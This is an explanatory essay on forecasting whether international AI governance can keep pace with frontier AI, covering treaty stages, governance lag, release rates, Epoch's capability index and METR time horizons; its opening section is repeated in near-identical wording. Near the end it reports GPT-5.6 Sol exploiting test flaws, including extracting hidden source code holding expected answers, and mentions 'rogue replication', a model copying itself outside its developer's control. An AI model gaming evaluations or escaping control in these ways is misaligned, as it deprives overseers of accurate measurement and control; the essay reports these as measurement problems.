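# Can International AI Governance Keep Pace with Frontier AI? How to Forecast It

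## What "keeping pace" means and how it can be measured

International AI governance is the set of declarations, company promises, technical standards and treaties that governments and firms use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. The hardest models to govern are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they appear. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading models, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. People use these models nearly everywhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of what international bodies might do, points out that national rules may fail even inside the country that passes them, because the models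 and their misuse cross borders.

Forecasting whether international rules can keep pace with frontier models means predicting whether the rules will be working before the relevant capabilities make them too late. Informed people give opposite answers, often because they mean different things by "pace" and "governance".

Two speakers at the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, judged pace by different standards. Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, spoke as head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. She was proud that the UN had "moved much faster" on AI than on the Internet, taking three years rather than a decade to get from mainstream use to a global meeting. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026), in *Secretary-General, at First Global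 Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, warned that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with.

Both can be right, because the answer depends on the measure. Bogdan-Martin was counting years, and the comparison reverses if we count users. Guterres said the Internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, so governments held their first world meeting on the Internet about five years before it had a billion users, and their first on AI about a year after AI did. A third measure is capability. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 35 to 500 in three years.

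### Five levels of governance

The meaning of "governance" varies just as much. It can mean any of five things, which differ in whom they bind, how firmly, and when they count as having taken effect.

| Level | Whom it binds | It takes effect when |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | States, politically but not legally | States adopt the text |
| Voluntary company commitments | The companies that sign, through their reputation | The companies do what they promised |
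| Technical standard | Developers who choose it, or whose customers or laws demand it | A standards body has published it and developers apply it |
| Treaty in force | The states that have ratified it | The treaty enters into force |
| Treaty with working verification | The same states, subject to checks | The parties can detect a serious violation |

Declarations and voluntary commitments are soft law, meaning international commitments that are not legally binding. In Geneva, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge under which companies would test any system a child can reach. The pledge would be soft law unless governments wrote it into law. A technical standard is a document from a recognised standards body on how to build, test or manage something. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

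International governance can keep pace with frontier AI at one level and fall behind at another. For declarations, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists a UN advisory body in 2023, the Global Digital Compact that all 193 member states adopted in 2024, and two permanent bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, in August 2025. For verification, no treaty on frontier models has working checks. An optimist who cites the Compact and a sceptic who cites the missing inspectors therefore don't disagree about the facts.

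Surveys have the same problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a method in which a panel of experts rates statements about the future and gives reasons. One statement was that by the end of the decade "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist through multilateral treaties or governance bodies. Most of the experts rated this as highly desirable but considerably less probable. The probability rating is hard to interpret because an expert thinking of a scientific panel and one thinking of an inspectorate would be rating different events.

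States often don't move through the levels in the table in order. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its parties since 1975 and has never had a verification system. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has the reverse problem, as its monitoring stations were detecting nuclear tests years ago although the treaty had not become binding. A higher level also doesn't always do more good. A promise that every frontier developer keeps may prevent more harm than a treaty that the states with frontier developers have not joined.

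Much of the confusion about treaties arises because each one has several dates. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Negotiators first settle a text, and governments sign it. Signing signals that a state intends to join but does not yet oblige it to carry out the terms. For that, the state must ratify the treaty, or formally consent to be bound by it. In many countries ratification needs a vote in parliament, and in the United States two thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty becomes binding on the date it enters into force, usually after the number of ratifications specified in its text. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because its text requires ratification by 44 listed states, and several have not ratified it. Even after a treaty enters into force, it binds only the states that have ratified it, so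 for frontier AI, which states have ratified matters as much as the date.

### Governance lag and tolerable lag

Governance lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when an international rule on it takes effect. Tolerable lag is the longest governance lag that still lets a rule prevent most of a given harm. Judging whether governance is keeping pace requires both numbers.

Suppose that in March 2027 a company finishes the first model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that a treaty requiring safeguards on such models enters into force in September 2029. The governance lag is 30 months. If an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has the same ability by March 2028, the safeguards can cover only developers who still control their models, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The tolerable lag was therefore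 about 12 months, and the treaty is about 18 months late. For unlabelled AI advertising, a nuisance that regulators can mostly undo, the tolerable lag might be five years, and a rule with the same 30-month lag would arrive 30 months before that limit.

So the forecast needs three quantities:

- $C$, the date on which a frontier model crosses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a particular serious harm becomes possible;
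- $R$, the date on which a rule at the chosen level takes effect;
- $L$, the tolerable lag for that harm.

The governance lag is $R - C$, and the rule is in time if

$$R - C \le L.$$

The lag can be negative, meaning that a rule covers a technology before it exists. The ban on biological weapons covers pathogens that nobody had designed when states wrote it, because it prohibits agents based on their purpose rather than a list of organisms.

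None of the three is easy to observe. $C$ concerns what a model can do, which seems the right thing to track. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that Matthijs Maas, who works on global AI governance, is sceptical about banning AI techniques, which are either dual-use or hard to match to identifiable harms, and prefers rules about capabilities. But a capability can exist inside a company for months before outsiders learn of it. The Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own internal risk thresholds, so the date of public release is a poor proxy for $C$.

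*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots, distinguishes observational, institutional and distributive lags. The first two carry over directly to frontier models. The paper proposes measuring the observational lag by reporting latency (how long information takes to reach the authorities) and the institutional lag by institutional response time. Separating the two helps because they need different remedies. For example, faster diplomacy does not help if no government knows that a capability exists.

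$R$ can also mislead, because a rule can be in force and still miss its target. Some current approaches impose risk-management duties only on models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computing power while it is answering, which may undermine such thresholds. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether a rule undermined in this way counts as having taken effect, and if the question is about preventing harm, it shouldn't.

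$L$ differs from one harm to the next by years, so a single overall answer to the "keeping pace" question will always hide something.

### Why rules tend to come late

Lawyers call the general pattern the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the results of the Arizona State University project that gave the problem its name. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor there, argues that the gap has two causes besides the speed of technology. Lawmakers write for a static world, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could correct their laws have become slower in recent decades. His example of the first is American air-pollution law. In 1990 Congress tied graded requirements for polluted areas to the ozone standard of the day, although the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection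 Agency to review that standard periodically. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the requirements stopped making sense. Computing-power thresholds have a very similar problem. Marchant's remedies include sunset clauses (a law lapses unless legislators renew it), mandatory periodic reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions.

Marchant's evidence, mostly American cases and expert testimony, shows that long lags happen but is too limited to predict how long the next one will be. One respondent in the Delphi study called the claim that regulation lags innovation "an old argument and not universally true", because regulation can state expectations that later technologies have to meet. The biological weapons ban supports this view. Still, I expect lag to be worse between states than within one.

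## What "keeping pace" means and how it can be measured

International AI governance is the set of declarations, company promises, technical standards and treaties that governments and firms use to try to steer AI across borders. The hardest models to govern are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they appear. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading models, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. People use these models nearly everywhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of what international bodies might do, points out that national rules may fail even inside the country that passes them, because both the models and their misuse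 cross borders.

International rules keep pace with frontier models if they are working before the capabilities they are meant to govern make them too late. Whether they will do so is a forecasting question, and informed people give opposite answers, often because they mean different things by "pace" and "governance".

Two speakers at the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, judged pace differently. In *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2026), head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, was proud that the UN had "moved much faster" on AI than on the Internet. It took three years to get from mainstream use to a global meeting on AI, compared with a decade for the Internet. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses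 Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) warned that the deployment of AI was outpacing everyone, including its builders.

Both can be right, because Bogdan-Martin was counting years, and the comparison reverses if we count users. Guterres said the Internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. By his figures, governments held their first world meeting on the Internet about five years before its billionth user, and their first on AI about a year after. Measuring capability gives yet another answer. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly 35- to 500-fold in three years.

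### Five levels of governance

"Governance" is just as ambiguous. It can mean any of five things, which differ in whom they bind, how firmly, and when they count as having taken effect.

| Level | Whom it binds | It takes effect when |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | States, politically but not legally | States adopt the text |
| Voluntary company commitments | The companies that sign, through their reputation | The companies do what they promised |
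| Technical standard | Developers who choose it, or whose customers or laws demand it | A standards body has published it and developers apply it |
| Treaty in force | The states that have ratified it | The treaty becomes binding |
| Treaty with working verification | The same states, subject to checks | The parties can detect a serious violation |

Declarations and voluntary commitments are soft law, which means international commitments that are not legally binding. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva, under which companies would test any system a child can access. The pledge would be soft law unless governments wrote it into statute. A technical standard is a document from a recognised standards body on how to build, test or manage something. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

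Governance can keep pace at one level and fall behind at another. The UN has a record of declarations and new institutions. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists an advisory body in 2023, the Global Digital Compact that all 193 member states adopted in 2024, and two new bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, in August 2025. But no treaty on frontier models has working verification. An optimist who cites the Compact and a sceptic who cites the lack of inspectors therefore don't disagree about the facts.

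Surveys have the same problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Policy Delphi, in which a panel of experts rates statements about the future and gives reasons. One statement was that by the end of the decade "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist through multilateral treaties or governance bodies. Most of the experts rated this highly desirable but considerably less probable. The probability rating is hard to interpret because an expert thinking of a scientific panel and one thinking of an inspectorate would be rating different events.

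States often do not move through the table's levels in order. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its parties since 1975 but has never had a verification system. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring stations detected North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 onward, although the treaty had not become binding. A higher level also does not always do more good. A promise that every frontier developer keeps may prevent more harm than a treaty that the developers' home states have not joined.

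A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Each treaty has several dates, and people often confuse them. Negotiators first settle a text, and governments then sign it. Signing signals that a state intends to join but does not yet oblige it to carry out the terms. The state must also ratify the treaty, or formally consent to be bound, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. (In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree.) The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a number of ratifications set in its text. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because its text requires ratification by 44 listed states, and several have not ratified it. Even after entry into force, a treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, so for frontier AI, which states have joined matters as much as the date.

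### Governance lag and tolerable lag

Governance lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when an international rule on it takes effect. Tolerable lag is the longest governance lag that still lets a rule prevent most of a given harm.

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes the first model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus in March 2027, and a treaty requiring safeguards on such models enters into force in September 2029. The governance lag is 30 months. But by March 2028, an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has the same ability. From then on, safeguards can cover only developers who still control their models, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The tolerable lag was therefore about 12 months, and the treaty is about 18 months late. For unlabelled AI advertising, whose harm regulators can mostly undo,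 the tolerable lag might be five years, so a rule with the same 30-month lag would arrive with 30 months to spare.

So the forecast needs three quantities:

- $C$, the date on which a frontier model crosses a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a particular serious harm becomes possible;
- $R$, the date on which a rule at the chosen level takes effect;
- $L$, the tolerable lag for that harm.

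The governance lag is $R - C$, and the rule is in time if

$$R - C \le L.$$

The lag is negative when a rule predates what it covers. For example, the ban on biological weapons covers pathogens that nobody had designed when states wrote it, because it prohibits a purpose rather than a list of organisms.

$C$ concerns what a model can do, however it was built, and that seems the right thing to track. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that Matthijs Maas, who works on global AI governance, is sceptical of banning AI techniques and prefers to focus on capabilities. His reason is that techniques are either dual-use or hard to match to identifiable harms. But a capability can exist inside a company for months before outsiders learn of it. The Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed their own internal risk thresholds. The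 date of public release is therefore a poor proxy for $C$.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other physical machines, divides the lag into observational, institutional and distributive lags. The first two also apply directly to frontier models, and the paper proposes a measure for each: reporting latency and institutional response time. They need different remedies, because faster diplomacy does nothing about a capability that no government has heard of.

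Measuring $R$ can also go wrong, because a rule can be in force and still miss its target. Some current approaches use the computing power spent on training a model to decide whether risk-management duties apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers can now also raise a model's capability by using more computing power when the model answers, which may undermine such thresholds. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether a rule undermined in this way counts as having taken effect. If the question is about preventing harm, it shouldn't.

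$L$ differs from one harm to the next, possibly by years, so any single answer to the question of keeping pace will hide something.

### Why rules tend to come late

Lawyers call the general pattern the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is the standard source. The book came out of a project at Arizona State University and brought together lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor there, argues that fast technology is only half of the problem. The other half is that lawmakers write for a static world, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could correct their laws have become slower in recent decades. His example is American air-pollution law, where in 1990 Congress tied a scale of requirements for polluted areas to the ozone standard of the day, although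 the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard periodically. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the requirements stopped making sense. Computing-power thresholds have much the same weakness. Marchant's remedies include sunset clauses (a law lapses unless legislators renew it), mandatory periodic reviews, and broad principles instead of detailed prescriptions.

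The chapter relies largely on American cases and expert testimony, which is enough to show that long lags happen but too little to predict how long the next one will be. One respondent in the Delphi study also objected that the claim that regulation lags innovation is "an old argument and not universally true", because regulation can state expectations that later technologies have to meet. The biological weapons ban supports this objection. Still, international regulation probably lags further behind than Marchant's domestic cases suggest, because there is no world legislature and each state has to consent for itself.

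David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to write rules earlier. While a technology is young, society can still change its course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In the meantime, the technology becomes entrenched as other technologies come to depend on it, until changing it means changing them as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law-review article, describes how groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it at this stage and obstruct control.

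The Panel's 2026 report describes an "evidence dilemma", a modern version of the Collingridge dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act.

How strict the dilemma is remains debatable. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and power, and observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also doubt that the assumptions still hold, because so much research now starts from a practical purpose that people can debate before any product exists. Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that most writers cite the problem and skip his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions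 that are easy to reverse. For the forecast, the dilemma means that an early $R$ carries a risk. A rule that states write before anyone understands the capability is more likely to miss it, and a rule that misses should not count as a success.

### Estimating dates from past cases

Nobody can observe $R$ for a treaty that does not exist yet, so forecasters start from earlier treaty negotiations. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set. If 8 of 20 comparable negotiations led to a treaty in force within five years, the base rate is 40%. The 20 must include negotiations that failed or are ongoing, because averaging only the finished treaties makes diplomacy look faster than it is.

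A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for an AI treaty entering into force is 10% a year, the chance that it does so within five years is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. This is less than five times 10% because each year's 10% applies only if the treaty has not already entered into force.

Hazard rates are more useful than an average duration because they can change over time. If a serious accident raised the rate to 40% in the third year alone, the five-year chance would rise from 41% to about 61%. But $R$ and $C$ would then no longer be independent. An accident serious enough to speed up negotiations is probably also a sign that some model has already crossed the threshold, in which case part of the tolerable lag will have passed before the negotiations speed up.

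## How fast frontier AI models are released and improve

The date $C$ on which a frontier model crosses a capability threshold depends on how fast frontier models improve. People measure that speed in three ways and often mix them up. They count the models that companies release, count the days between record-setting models (those that score higher than every earlier model on a chosen capability measure), or estimate how fast capability grows. These measures can diverge, because a company could release ten variants of one model in a month without advancing the frontier, and a single new model can bring half a year's usual progress. Only growth in capability bears directly on $C$, but releases are the easiest to count.

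### Counting releases

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship models from seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026. The mean gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that software compiled at a user's request, finds much shorter gaps using a tracker of ten labs.

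| | Segreto | Keenable |
|---|---|---|
| Labs covered | 7 | 10 |
| Releases in 2023 | 8 (from 14 March) | 21 |
| Releases in 2024 | 12 | 55 |
| Releases in 2025 | 24 | 84 |
| Releases in 2026 | 23 (to 16 July) | 55 (to 31 July) |
| Mean gap in 2025 | 14 days | 4.3 days |

Both counts rise steeply, but one is 3.5 times the other for 2025. Minor variants probably explain much of the difference. For example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on 9 July 2026. Segreto counts a family launched on one day as a single release, but a tracker that counts every version would add three.

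The measured release rate also depends on which labs are counted. If eight companies each release a model every month or two, the industry as a whole releases one almost weekly, though no single company comes close to that pace. In Segreto's figures for individual labs, Anthropic's mean gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Part of this drop can happen only once, because it comes from labs switching from rare flagship releases to shipping improvements in small steps. Segreto extends the industry curve to one release a day around 2029 but warns readers not to trust that projection, partly for this reason.

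Sources differ on which models count as frontier. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had not released a frontier language model for fifteen months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark as released on 8 April 2026, but the model scored six points below the record at the time on Epoch's index, so one could reasonably exclude it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

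Comparing models from different years takes a common scale. A single benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, cannot provide one for long, because the best models eventually score near 100% and the benchmark stops telling them apart. Epoch AI therefore combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

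$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(\theta_m - d_b)}}$$

Here $s_{mb}$ is the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $\theta_m$ is the model's general capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is the steepness of its curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates the difficulties by fitting all the curves together. If models that do well on most benchmarks do badly on one, the fit gives that one a high difficulty. Because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

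Epoch's units are arbitrary, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't necessarily increase danger by the same amount.

The index has weaknesses that matter for forecasting. Epoch re-estimates every score when new results arrive, so an unchanged model's score can change. Developers can train for popular benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores. A high score also does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

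### The gap between record-setting models

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, came out in September 2024. Between then and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models held the record on Epoch's index at release.

| Model | Release date | Score | Lead over previous record | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | – | – |
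| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
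| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The twelve gaps between records total 635 days, an average of about 53 days each. The first six average 65 days and the last six 41, which suggests that the pace has increased somewhat. At 53 days per record, a two-year treaty negotiation would span about fourteen new records.

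Some of these records beat the previous one by too little to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but Epoch's 90% interval for its score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. If a new record had to beat the old one by at least one point, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 would drop out, and the mean gap between records would rise to 65 days.

The mean also leaves out the gap that was still open when Epoch collected the data on 1 September 2026, so it makes AI progress look faster than it is. By then Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 84 days, longer than any model since o1. None of the twenty other models in Epoch's data released in that time had beaten it.

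The record was broken again in the autumn. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter put it at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than in Lee's article. These two records hardly change the average gap. The series now covers 788 days and fourteen gaps, with a mean of 56 days, or 53 if Fable 5.1 also held the record for a time.

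The choice of measure affects the results more. On the rival index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points, so Astra set no outright record there. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Keenable reports that on another index, the average gap between record-setters, taken over the latest five records, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The same average from Epoch's data fell more gradually, from 58 to 48 to 41 days. A forecaster who uses record gaps should name the index.

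### How fast capability grows

Counting records ignores how much each one improves on the last, which has changed more than the time between records. From February to September 2024, models set new records on Epoch's index about every 49 days, much as they did later. But Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together raised the record by fewer than four points, less than o1 alone did.

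Epoch estimates the growth rate by fitting straight lines through the record-setting models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost five points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by 42 points during a three-year treaty negotiation, more than the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

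An apparent kink in a trend line can result from where the analyst chooses to place it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, described below), a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted later models, then added the next data point and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months.

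On the index, the time horizon and the mathematics score, the best predictor was two separate trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Epoch reached the same conclusion when it ran the tests on daily values interpolated between records, which prevented a month with many releases from looking like faster progress.

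WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests labs have not trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The skills behind some dangerous capabilities, such as laboratory work with pathogens, are harder to check automatically. The faster trend may not apply to them, so an estimate of $C$ for those harms should have wider error bars than the index suggests.

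Estimates of the timing and size of the change also vary. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, describes the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. If the speed-up is dated to Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it is dated one model later, to Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the starting point by one model more than doubles the estimated rate, so the estimate is a poor basis for a forecast.

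Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 needs similar caution. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data up to June, predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The score is therefore at the top edge of the range and about five months ahead of the line. Part of the gap comes from Epoch's re-estimation of scores, and one model is not enough to establish a faster trend. Still, a forecaster who assumes 14 points a year should also test a faster rate.

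### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

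*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse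 on messier work.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and reported a doubling time of about four months since 2023. The two figures cover different periods and use different task sets.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
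|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

About half of the drop in doubling time from 196 to 131 days comes from starting the trend in 2023, and the other half comes from the new tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR's interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would grow almost 300-fold during a two-year negotiation.

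The Epoch index offers a rough check on METR's doubling time of 131 days. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days. Both measures depend heavily on programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it makes about four months a sensible central estimate.

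METR's estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. It timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the other 26. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 5.3 hours, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. If the estimates doubled every 89 to 131 days after Opus 4.5, frontier models would pass 16 hours between April and June 2026. METR added the warning in May, when it published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

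Since then, METR has had trouble finding the upper limit of models' abilities. In June 2026, it could not find one for Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend (METR, 2026). Cheating also makes measurement harder. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol made more attempts to exploit flaws in the tests than any other public model it had run in its standard setup, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. By November, METR's assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentioned the growing difficulty of measurement in its full title. These difficulties are a serious problem for regulators who want to tie legal duties to a measured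 time horizon, because the measure fails for the models they most need to cover.

### Why public release is an imperfect clock

Most of these estimates date a model by its public release, but a developer can use a model long before then. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers used the models before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

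Companies rarely publish how long this internal period lasts, but the dates of outside tests give a lower bound. METR published its evaluation of the finished GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the release date Epoch lists. METR's tests usually take at least one or two weeks, so the finished model probably existed three or four weeks before the public could use it. The interval can be longer when a company restricts access. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use, on 9 June, 63 days later. Epoch's public data do not include Mythos Preview, so the record series above omits it.

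A frontier model may not have a single release date. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations first and to ordinary subscribers over the following days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, suspended access to it and later restored it. The public version of a model may also be weaker than the one inside the company. Fable 5 declined some requests for safety reasons, and evaluators could send those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Some "Fable 5" scores therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

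In the forecast, the governance lag $R - C$ is the time from first internal use to release plus the time from release to the rule. Leaving out the two months before release matters little if the tolerable lag is five years, but they take up a third of a tolerable lag of six months.

Which date to use for $C$ depends on the harm. Outsiders cannot misuse a model before they have access to it, so the public release date is a fair starting point for most misuse. For harms that require a downloadable model, the date is later. In cybersecurity, for example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones. Other dangers can begin inside the company before public deployment. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max names two of these, AI that automates AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside its developer's control.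 METR therefore extrapolated capability trends six months beyond the model it was testing. At one record every 53 days, six months covers about three new records.

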